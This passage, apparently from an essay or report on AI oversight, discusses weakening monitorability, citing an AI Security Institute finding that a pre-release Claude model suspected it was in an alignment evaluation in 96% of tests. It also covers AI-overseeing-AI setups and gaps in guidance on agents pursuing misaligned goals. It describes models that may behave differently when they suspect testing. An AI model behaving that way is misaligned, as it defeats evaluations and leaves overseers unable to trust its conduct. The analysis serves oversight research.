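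If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, that protection will shrink as they improve, and monitoring will have to replace what is lost. The AI Security Institute found that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may behave differently in real use, so a monitor's test results may not show how well the monitor would catch a rogue agent.

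The Singapore group reported that nearly all frontier AI systems have some monitoring, but that its rigor varies and the monitors are imperfect. It was particularly concerned that companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which can leave their staff unable to tell whether the oversight works. Nobody has verified that the AI overseers are aligned. A supervisor who receives an alert from one of them is therefore relying on one unverified model's report on another, and a longer veto window would help her only if she could check that report against other evidence.

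The group's practical advice on pausing agents and asking for human approval covers malfunctioning, compromised or misused agents. It explicitly excludes agents that work as built and effectively pursue misaligned goals, the case that people worried about rogue AI fear most.
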